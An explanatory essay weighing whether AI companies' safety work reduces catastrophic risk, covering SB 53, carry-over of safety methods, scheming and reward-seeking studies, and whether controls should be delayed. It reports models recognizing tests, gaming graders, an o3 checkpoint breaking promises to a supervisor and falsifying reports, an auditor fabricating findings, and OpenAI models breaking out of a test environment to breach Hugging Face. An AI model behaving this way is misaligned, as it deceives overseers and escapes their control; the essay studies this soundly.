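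Karnofsky divides the credit differently. He says he helped develop the idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because they had noticed companies wanted to look responsible and might accept voluntary commitments. By his account, outsiders did much of the design, and Anthropic's contribution was to go first. Some company had to do that, but crediting Anthropic with the whole effect would overstate its contribution.

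A company can also copy another's safety policy more easily than it can show the same restraint, and Anthropic and three of its rivals have since weakened their pledges to pause. Karnofsky had already warned that anyone who trusted a company because of an "ironclad commitment" in such a policy would be disappointed. He prefers to judge companies by their whole record of decisions.

Karnofsky bases his hopes for cheaper measures on the campaign for cage-free eggs. Advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to stop selling eggs from caged hens. The change was cheap and protests were embarrassing, so some companies agreed, and the rest quickly followed. Karnofsky puts compliance at about 50%, perhaps more, and considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful program. He thinks there are many similar measures in AI that would make the world safer without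 making a company fall behind in the race.

The analogy is imperfect because one farm's cages don't harm the hens freed on another, whereas a terrorist refused help with biological weapons by nine AI companies can go to a tenth that doesn't refuse. Amodei also writes that the worst companies can endanger everyone, however good the best ones are. Karnofsky answers that partial adoption still helps, because the side with 90% of the resources usually wins, and responsible companies' AI systems could detect and counter rogue ones.

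Amodei is less confident of this. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the supposedly good systems might fail at the same time as the bad ones, and some technologies favor the attacker. Karnofsky's answer seems fairly strong for cyberattacks, where defenders with better AI can find and repair weaknesses first. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, which spreads by itself while defenders are still organizing vaccinations.

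### How practices become law

Laws can extend safety practices to companies that wouldn't adopt them voluntarily. In his 2023 post, Karnofsky imagined the leading companies regulating themselves, employees and investors pressing newer ones to follow, and governments eventually turning the same principles into regulations and treaties.

California's SB 53 has followed part of this route. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some of them reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. The process was hardly smooth. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to propose a policy. Anthropic supported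 the bill that resulted, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) explains. Its main requirements for the largest developers are these:

| Duty | Timing |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Review it every year, and publish any major change, with reasons, within 30 days |
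| Publish a report on each new frontier model, with summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and of outsiders' part in them | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
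| Give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and don't retaliate against those who use it | Always |

The most important part of SB 53 may be its requirement that companies comply with their own safety frameworks. Ignoring a framework, which in 2024 meant breaking a promise, is now illegal. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

But SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. The maximum civil penalty listed by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in the law's top tier. An earlier draft analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final version only requires companies to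 describe how they use outside assessors, which is cheaper.

A cynic could explain this support as self-interest. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little by supporting a law that makes its rivals publish one, and it may hope to head off something stricter. Amodei gives a different explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write detailed rules that would work, so it made sense to start with disclosure and use the evidence to design better laws later.

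Amodei's later proposals make this easier to believe. He now wants the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model above a compute threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Such a law would cost Anthropic far more than SB 53 does, though it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

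Some evidence suggests that the weaker kind of law spreads. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has since helped pass transparency laws in New York and Illinois. He also says that other AI companies are coming around to positions Anthropic has held for years. None of these three laws would have required a company to keep its classifiers.

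### From the premises to a lower risk

Suppose a new safety method would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point if it worked on very capable systems and the leading companies used it. Someone fairly optimistic might give it a 30% chance of working and, if it works, a 50% chance of adoption. The expected reduction is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 percentage points. A pessimist who put these chances at 3% and 20% would get 0.006 percentage points.

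The pessimist's figure is 25 times smaller but still above zero, and 0.006% of eight billion people is 480,000. Defenders of company safety work are often unmoved by doubts about whether a method will work or whether rivals will copy it, because such doubts reduce the estimated benefit but don't make it negative. A critic who claims that the work raises the risk has to show that it does some harm of its own, for instance by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. 80,000 Hours accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback has arguably done this, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

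The size of the benefit depends on how close the world already is to success. Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling AI about as badly as it could, yet he puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly even. He imagines a period in which AI systems are about as capable as people and somewhat misaligned, but not all seeking power. Fairly simple precautions would be enough to get useful work out of them, and a few months of that work might amount to millions of person-years of research on making their successors safe. If such a period is coming, the monitoring and security that companies are building now could matter a great deal, provided that methods developed on today's models still work on the systems of that period and on the more capable ones that follow.

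## Whether methods that work on today's models carry over to far more capable ones

AI companies have tested their safety methods only on models too weak to cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone who expects these methods to lower existential risk therefore assumes **carry-over**, meaning that the methods, or what researchers learn from today's models, will still work on far more capable ones.

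The optimist described earlier gave a new safety method a 30% chance of working on very capable systems, and the pessimist gave it 3%. Each figure is the chance that the method works on current models multiplied by the chance that it carries over if it does. If both people put the first chance at 75%, the optimist must put the second at 40% and the pessimist at 4%. If the company's tests then remove all doubt that the method works on current models, the optimist's overall estimate rises to 40% and the pessimist's to 4%. Further tests can't raise either estimate unless they also provide evidence about carry-over.

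### What the work is aimed at

Some safety work is much more likely to carry over than other work, depending mainly on what it has to stop.

| Target | Typical work | What could make it fail on stronger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product behavior | Training a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and admit mistakes | People can't tell good work from work that only looks good |
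| Misuse | Classifiers that block help with biological weapons | Attackers have more to gain and use AI of their own |
| Hidden aims | Audits, interpretability, tests for deception | The model recognizes the tests |
| Control of systems more capable than their overseers | Monitoring, limits on access, weaker models that check stronger ones | The overseers don't understand what the system is doing |

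Safeguards against misuse probably carry over fairly well to far more capable models, because the opponent is still a person. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a virus does much the same job however capable the model behind it is, as long as the model isn't itself trying to get the instructions out. Companies can also test these safeguards by paying people to attack them. But the safeguards don't address scenarios in which an AI system causes a catastrophe by itself.

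Users notice most faults in how AI products behave, so work on that behavior benefits from constant feedback. The work gets harder as models take on tasks that people can't check. Someone who can't follow a 500-page proof can only reward a model for writing one that looks right, so the model may learn to write proofs that look right even when they're wrong.

Customers don't complain about aims that a model hides from them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, found behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several frontier models and tried an early method for reducing it.

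Control starts from the assumption that alignment may have failed. OpenAI's system for monitoring its most capable models is an example, since it looks for suspicious reasoning whatever the model's aims are. It depends on overseers who can recognize a dangerous plan when they read one.

The hardest safety work to test is the work that matters most if AI itself is the danger. Companies can test misuse safeguards and product training under nearly real conditions. But to study hidden aims, researchers often have to plant them in a model first, and to study control of a superintelligence, they need a stand-in because none exists yet.

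### The case for gradual carry-over

AI companies can move from today's chatbots to superintelligence in small steps. They can build a model slightly more capable than the last, test it, fix the problems they find and use the fixed model to help test the next one. Existing methods then only have to work on the next model, and each step gives researchers a better model to study and better AI assistants to study it with.

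How well this works depends on how many failures researchers notice. Suppose that 20 such steps separate current models from ones that could escape human control, and that each step has a 2% chance of making an essential method stop working. Without repairs, the chance of getting through all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If researchers notice and repair nine failures in ten, the chance of a lasting failure falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of getting through all 20 rises to 0.998^20, or 96%. If they notice and repair only one in ten, it rises only to about 70%, so a safety team helps much less when failures are hard to notice.

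Methods from an exercise on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden objective later informed audits of production models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise, in which four human teams investigated a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

AI systems are also beginning to do some of this inspection. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other models and find behaviors that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a much larger model, and rarely raised false alarms. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behavior came from training rather than instructions. So an overseer can improve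 without being as large as the models it inspects, and more work of this kind may help oversight keep up with more capable models.

Rosu and Wang at first rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, or simply for naming the planted behavior, and it learned to manufacture alarming results or announce conclusions it had not established. They noticed, switched to a judge that compared two investigations of the same target, and added targets with no hidden behavior. This is how gradual progress is supposed to work, but in this case people could see the fault by reading the transcripts.

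OpenAI has evidence that good behavior can spread from one subject to another. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, science, education and other subjects. The models beat a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks. More such training probably makes current models better behaved in situations nobody thought to include, but the benchmarks can't show whether it would do the same for a much more capable model.

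A safety team's experience carries over to more capable models, along with its techniques. A team that has tested ten models knows how long the tests take, which results its executives will take seriously and how to delay a release, and it will need that knowledge if the eleventh model is dangerous.

### The case against

All this repair work requires that failures show up in tests and that the company can still correct the model. Pessimists expect that neither will hold for a sufficiently capable model.

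Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having dangerous aims, and a model without them always passes a certain test. If a dangerous model passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 2%. If a dangerous model can recognize the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%. Running the test a hundred more times would hardly help, because a model that recognizes it once will probably recognize it again.

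According to OpenAI, current models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which has influenced the results of alignment tests, and more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled training environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled a test. In some cases the models' ordinary performance scores held steady or improved while a shortcut became more common, and some shortcuts were harder to remove once a model had learned them. A company could miss these problems if it responded by running more tests of final answers, but it might catch them by inspecting its training environments.

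Apollo Research has changed its priorities for a related reason. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that tests for scheming had become its second priority, because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now puts more effort into studying how trends such as longer training tasks shape behavior. Apollo is known for these tests, which gives weight to its view that a good result on today's model proves little about its successor.

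A model may also change after it has passed its safety tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models that start with modest, selfish motives could develop more ambitious and coordinated ones during deployment, for example through context that many copies share. Redwood therefore warns against assuming that a model's motives at the start of deployment will last. If this is right, more testing before release is a poor substitute for monitoring models afterwards.

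A model that could resist correction would be an even bigger problem. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company could study what had happened and try again. If a model could stop its developers from changing it, they would not get a second attempt, so the methods they were using when it gained that ability would already have to be good enough.

This argument is closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei criticizes the pessimists for assuming that an AI system will pursue one narrow goal. In practice, he writes, models are "vastly more psychologically complex" and inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Yudkowsky replied that the single goal was only meant to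 simplify the explanation, and that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred simple things would still turn almost everything within reach into some of them.

Yudkowsky's reply is convincing about the number of goals. It is less convincing about the other part of Amodei's claim, that motives learned from human writing may be compatible with human survival. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, and the mostly decent behavior of today's chatbots fits either theory, because pessimists also expect AIs to behave decently while they are weak.

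The pessimists' argument is most worrying if models learn to recognize tests and to resist correction at about the same time. So far, frontier models sometimes recognize tests, but their developers can still retrain them, read much of their reasoning and alter their internals. This gives researchers time to safely study models that behave differently when they recognize a test. How much researchers learn will depend on whether they can tell a safer model from one that is only better at passing tests.

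### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. The title means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The simplest way to do this is to train a larger model, provided the safety benchmark rewards larger models.

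They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. A tiny model from the Qwen family scored −7.56, for example, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

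Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. When there are no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have capability ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety ranks of 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Unrelated rankings give a correlation near zero.

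Two of the benchmarks measured alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and in Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. So these alignment benchmarks correlated with capability tests about as strongly as those tests correlated with each other. A company could raise its alignment scores by spending more on computing power, without any safety work.

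A high correlation makes a high score poor evidence of what safety training has accomplished, but it doesn't prove that the training accomplishes nothing. If every company gave its models the same effective safety training, all their scores would rise, but their ranking and the correlation would stay the same. To find out what the training has accomplished, a company would have to compare models of equal capability with and without it, much as Jagadeesh and colleagues did when they matched the compute of their baseline.

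A safety property that improves with capability is also more likely to carry over to more capable models. If stronger models misunderstand instructions less often, that danger will shrink even if companies do nothing about it. More safety work on it then has little counterfactual effect, and the effort would do more good on problems that greater capability doesn't reduce or makes worse. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish that correlation. They added that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

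The models in the study are now far behind the frontier, so the exact percentages are out of date. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench also measure whether people, or a model imitating people, like an answer, which has little to do with whether a model has hidden aims. A harder problem arises when a model does well on an honesty test because it has inferred that the grader rewards honesty.

### Models that learn to please their grader

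In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the grader was built to reward, but the model may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a tendency researchers call **reward-seeking**. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

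Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, set the grader against the developer. Simply telling a model in its prompt that they disagree doesn't work well, because the model may take this for a test. So researchers from Apollo and OpenAI changed what the model believed, in four steps:

1. They invented two worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished.
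2. A language model wrote thousands of documents from each world, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. None of them described how an AI system behaves, since the model might simply have copied it.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The difference between the copies measures reward-seeking. It is the rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, minus the rate when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't. The difference would be about zero for a model that ignored both and negative for one that followed the developer.

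The experiment needed the contrast between the two parties. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper, reports that an earlier version of the experiment described only one party's wishes. The models then tended to assume that the other parties wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please.

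They applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. With about 300 attempts in each condition, the model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
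| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers found a similar trend for preferences with no moral content, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions sided with the grader more on average than the early ones did, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The model's preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

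To check the method, the researchers tried it on models whose habits they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests for reward. That model's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained separate models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which group each model was trained to please.

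This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking. It doesn't show how the version of o3 that customers used would have behaved, because it had safety training. The planted documents may also have had side effects. Both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version to below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The measurements cover only coding and a few honesty tests.

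Even so, the late version's 9% should worry anyone who relies on honesty scores, because a tester who saw only that figure would conclude that the model usually keeps its word. Training against dishonesty may have the same weakness, since it could teach a model which answers a grader punishes without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A company that did more of this training might raise its honesty score but gain little safety when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training. Measuring the gap before and after ordinary safety training would be particularly useful, because it would show whether the training reduces reward-seeking or only teaches the model what to say.

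Seeking high reward is very different from seeking to take over the world. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and gpt-oss-120b to cheat on various coding tasks. The cheating spread to tasks with a different structure, but the models did not become egregiously misaligned. A reward-seeking model might be fairly manageable as long as people control the rewards.

Redwood worries that such a model will try hard only where somebody can check its work. That would be a serious weakness in Karnofsky's plan to have roughly human-level AI systems make their successors safe, since much of that research would be hard to check. A reward-seeking model could give researchers a convincing alignment method that didn't work.

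### Why reward-seeking may spread

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, tries to explain when that should happen. It introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that if compute stays fixed, more varied training will favor strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

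Suppose, for example, that a company has enough compute for 100,000 training attempts. If it spreads them evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward on 10,000 attempts. If it spreads them over 1,000 kinds, the same trick can earn a reward on only 100. But the strategy of working out what the grader will reward can succeed on all 100,000 attempts in both cases, so variety reduces the rewards available to narrow tricks but not to this strategy. Doing what the developer intended also works on every kind of task, so variety alone doesn't make training favor it over working out what the grader will reward.

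An earlier mathematical toy model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests the same. In it, an AI starts with a small probability of reasoning about reward, and enough variety in training can make such reasoning dominate however small that probability is. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires variety to grow by a roughly constant factor to compensate.

These arguments imply that if a model can pass every safety exercise by working out what the grader wants, adding hundreds of varied exercises in the hope of making good behavior general could also strengthen reward-seeking. It would be safer to make graders harder to fool, or to find exercises on which a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave differently.

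The trend is not universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, the result is a reason not to treat reward-seeking as an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. vigji published the code and results so that others can look for the cause.

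### Looking beyond behavior

Interpretability may help where behavioral tests can't. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that Anthropic used to examine the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it. When researchers altered the internal representation of the grader in a newer model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

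Research that examines a model's internals has a better chance of carrying over than tests that only question the model, because good behavior alone doesn't hide what is happening inside. This research could still fail if more capable models represent their aims in ways that researchers can't recognize.

Rosu and Wang cite an earlier study in which automated auditing systems of the kind that companies use in production largely failed on models that researchers had deliberately made hard to audit. The result is bad for anyone who relies on such audits today, but fairly hopeful for people deciding where to put more effort, because the researchers know what each model is hiding and can tell whether the next auditor is better at finding it.

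## Whether the work would have happened anyway, and how it can do harm

Even the pessimist described earlier credited a new safety method with lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.006 percentage points. That estimate assumes that nobody else would have found the method and that using it does no harm, and both assumptions are doubtful. Companies pay for some safety work because it is profitable, so a donor who funds more of it, or an idealistic employee who does more of it, may only be saving them money. Safety work might also speed up AI development, or leave the public less worried than it should be.

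### The replacement argument

Some safety work is good for business, so a company that cares only about profit will fund it until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If someone else does the same kind of work for free, the company has less reason to do its own.

Suppose that Larch, the imaginary AI company, earns $1.50 from each extra dollar it spends on capabilities. Its first dollars of safety work earn more, because they fix the worst faults, but the return falls as the work goes on. Once Larch has x million dollars' worth of safety work, the next dollar earns 3 − 0.015x dollars. At $100 million this comes to $1.50, so Larch stops there. Now a donor pays outside researchers $20 million for work of the same kind. Larch needs to spend only $80 million to reach the same point, so it cuts its safety budget by $20 million and the total stays at $100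 million.

In effect, the donor has given Larch $20 million, and much of that will probably go to capabilities. A talented researcher who accepts lower pay because she believes in the cause also frees up money. If Larch pays her $400,000 and would have had to pay $600,000 for somebody equally good, it has an extra $200,000 a year to spend on the race. A free safety tool saves money for every company that uses it. But these savings are tiny next to what the companies spend on computing power, and even people who make the replacement argument don't think the savings matter much.

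No leading company publishes its safety budget, so outsiders can't see whether one shrinks after a donation. Real budgets are also cruder than Larch's. Executives don't know what the next dollar of safety work will earn, and many of them probably set budgets once a year and leave them alone. Replacement is therefore likely to be partial and slow. The argument still seems right about work that companies obviously want, such as making a chatbot follow instructions. A rough test for a donor is whether an AI company might publish much the same thing within a few months. If so, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

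### Work that companies would not replace

A company won't cut work that it was never going to pay for. According to Amodei, Anthropic's interpretability team spent about four years on research with no commercial value. A purely commercial rival would have had no such team to cut. Developers also don't have much reason to fund mathematical theory about systems far more capable than people, because all of them could use it and none could easily charge for it. A company has more reason to train its chatbot not to produce racist insults, because it gets most of the benefit. If half of the donor's $20 million buys work that Larch would have paid for and half buys work that it wouldn't, Larch cuts its own budget by $10 million, to $90 million, and the total rises to $110 million.

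Some companies also have motives besides profit. If Larch's leaders put half of the $20 million they save into safety research that earns nothing, the total again rises to $110 million. Anthropic's expensive classifiers against biological weapons suggest that at least one company has such motives. Saving such a company money could even be good, but only if the donor trusts its leaders to spend it well.

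Two teams with the same budget can also produce very different results. If a model fails a test for deception, one team might train it on similar tests until it passes, while another tries to find out why it was deceptive. The first approach is quicker and gives executives a better score to report, but it may produce a model that deceives people more skillfully. People who worry about extinction are more likely to insist on the second approach. This is a good reason for them to do safety work that companies would have paid for anyway, and people who make the replacement argument generally accept it.

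Doing safety work earlier can also be valuable, even if it would have happened anyway. Suppose that companies would build a reliable monitor for AI agents in 2029, but outside researchers could build one in 2027. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system arrives in the two years between, and that such a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without the monitor and a 10% chance with it. By building the monitor early, the researchers would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 × 10 points, or one percentage point.

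A change in incentives can do more than a donation. If a new liability law made every dollar of safety work worth 60 cents more to Larch, the next dollar would earn 3.6 − 0.015x, and Larch would raise its budget from $100 million to $140 million without any donation. People who make the replacement argument therefore tend to recommend political advocacy, or research on how countries could verify that others are keeping to an AI treaty. Companies would lobby against some of this, so part of the money spent on advocacy would also be lost. But they would have to pay for the lobbying, whereas free safety research saves them money.

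### Fewer warning signs, less concern

Incidents also change incentives. A **warning sign** is a visible incident that makes companies, governments or the public take AI risk more seriously. Commentators treated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as one. For example, Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* presented it as a lesson in the danger of neglecting safety. Such incidents lead people to put more effort into safety. That effort prevents further incidents, so people relax and the effort falls again, much as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. When one group does extra safety work that prevents incidents, others therefore do less.

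How much of the added effort is lost depends on how strongly companies and governments react to incidents. Suppose that without any safety work there would be 10 visible incidents a year, and that each $50 million of work prevents one. Companies and governments respond by spending $50 million a year for every incident that still occurs, so they settle at $250 million a year and five incidents. Then a donor adds $100 million a year, enough to prevent two more. Because there are fewer incidents, companies and governments gradually cut their own spending to $200 million. The result is four incidents a year, with total spending only $50 million higher than before.

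If companies and governments spent $200 million for every incident, there would be two incidents and $400 million in spending before the donation. The donor's $100 million would then raise total spending by only $20 million. Donations that prevent incidents therefore add least when companies and governments react strongly to incidents. If they barely react, almost the whole donation adds to the total. This feedback can make this kind of safety work much less effective without making it useless.

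This feedback can affect work that no company would have funded, because it depends on whether the work prevents visible incidents rather than on who would have paid for it. Some kinds of work are much more exposed to it than others. These are rough judgments:

| Kind of work | Would companies pay for it anyway? | Effect on visible warning signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training models to follow instructions | Mostly | Fewer |
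| Blocking help with biological weapons | Partly | Fewer |
| Monitoring AI agents inside a company | Increasingly | Fewer public incidents, more that staff catch privately |
| Testing models for deception | Partly | More, if the company publishes the results |
| Theory about systems far more capable than people | Hardly | Little effect for now |
| Ways of checking that countries keep to a treaty | Hardly | Little effect |

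The feedback is also a poor guide to how much safety work is enough, because people respond only to dangers they can see. A model that hides its aims may cause no incidents, and companies could then settle on far too little safety work. The adjustment is not smooth either. Small problems may go unnoticed until a large incident, and governments may then do too much or too little.

Some people who worry about extinction think that controls such as monitoring and limits on what a model can access can be slightly harmful if companies install them too early, because they prevent warning signs. While models are too weak to take over even without controls, an escape does limited damage and might frighten governments into signing a treaty. Controls become essential once models could take over without them but not with them. Models that can defeat any control will be safe only if their aims are safe.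 These people therefore want researchers to develop controls now, perhaps in secret, but want companies to install them only when models become capable enough to take over without them.

### Why waiting for incidents is a bad plan

Incidents hurt people, and the victims haven't agreed to suffer for the sake of a future treaty. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's records or shut down a power station might be an excellent warning, but a safety engineer who could have prevented it would have a hard time justifying that choice to the people it hurt. Declining to fund a safeguard is less objectionable than causing an accident, but a company's employees owe more to the people its products may injure than a donor choosing between charities does. Some philosophers have proposed using AI accidents to win support for a lasting ban on advanced AI, and others have replied that the plan has serious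 ethical and practical problems.

Safeguards also take time to build. Staff have to learn which alarms matter, fix the ones that go off constantly and persuade engineers to put up with the delays. A company that waited until models could take over would be using its safeguards for the first time when a mistake would be most dangerous. It also might not notice that models had become that capable. People who favor waiting admit that they don't know how long installing the safeguards would take.

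Even a small chance that models are already dangerous can outweigh the benefit of waiting to introduce controls. Suppose waiting raises the chance of a major warning sign by 10 percentage points, and such a sign would lower the chance of catastrophe by one point. Waiting then reduces the risk by 0.1 points. But if there is a 2% chance that models are already more dangerous than anyone realizes, and a 10% chance that such models would cause a catastrophe without controls, waiting also adds 0.2 points of risk. Different figures could reverse the result, but anyone who recommends waiting needs to be very sure that today's models are harmless.

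Alarm may not produce good policy, either. In August 2026, some weeks after the breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to show lawmakers a new model. When a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up in the meetings, Altman answered "not really", according to a note quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. Around the same time, the White House was sending the leading companies a draft framework for testing frontier models, but the executive order that called for a framework dates from June, before the breach.

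A frightened government may also pass the wrong law. In one economic model, a company builds a general-purpose AI and other companies adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the adapting companies can make the final product less safe. A politician eager to respond quickly to an AI accident at a bank might well choose such rules.

An incident is more likely to lead to good policy if someone can explain what happened and already has a proposal ready. One advocate in Germany found that politicians were often shocked by the details of the Hugging Face breach. But advocates can also explain dangers before anyone is harmed. Apollo and OpenAI's tests for scheming and Anthropic's experiments with cheating models produced alarming results in controlled conditions. California now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, so officials can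 at least learn about some failures before they grow. The worry about warning signs is therefore a better reason to make companies publish their failures than to allow more of them.

### Safety methods that improve the product

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) goes further than the replacement argument and gives four reasons for safety researchers to stay away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They can't keep up with the engineers who make models larger and connect them to more of the world. Their discoveries help the companies build products. Competition changes what their managers ask them to do. Their presence also makes the companies look responsible.

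A commenter on the essay pointed out that safety work is merely wasted if it is futile or if managers redirect it to something useless. Safety research raises the risk only if it speeds up AI development or leads people to trust AI companies more than they should.

There is good evidence that some safety research speeds up development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots much easier to sell, and the revenue paid for larger models. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that advises engineers against joining these companies lists several more possibilities. Interpretability research may show engineers how to make models more efficient. A test for dangerous abilities gives engineers a score to raise. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, depends on building AI that can match human researchers before anyone knows how to align it. Remmelt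 adds that a published study of dangerous abilities a model might have can give other researchers the idea of building them.

Safety methods can also let companies sell products that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory. Nobody would buy a household robot that occasionally injured a baby. If researchers fix that fault, the company can sell millions of robots. This is good if the remaining faults are small and researchers can fix them as they appear. But if the robots behave well until some later version becomes capable enough to be dangerous, fixing the early fault has removed the main obstacle to building that version. A company may also use safer systems as a reason to move faster.

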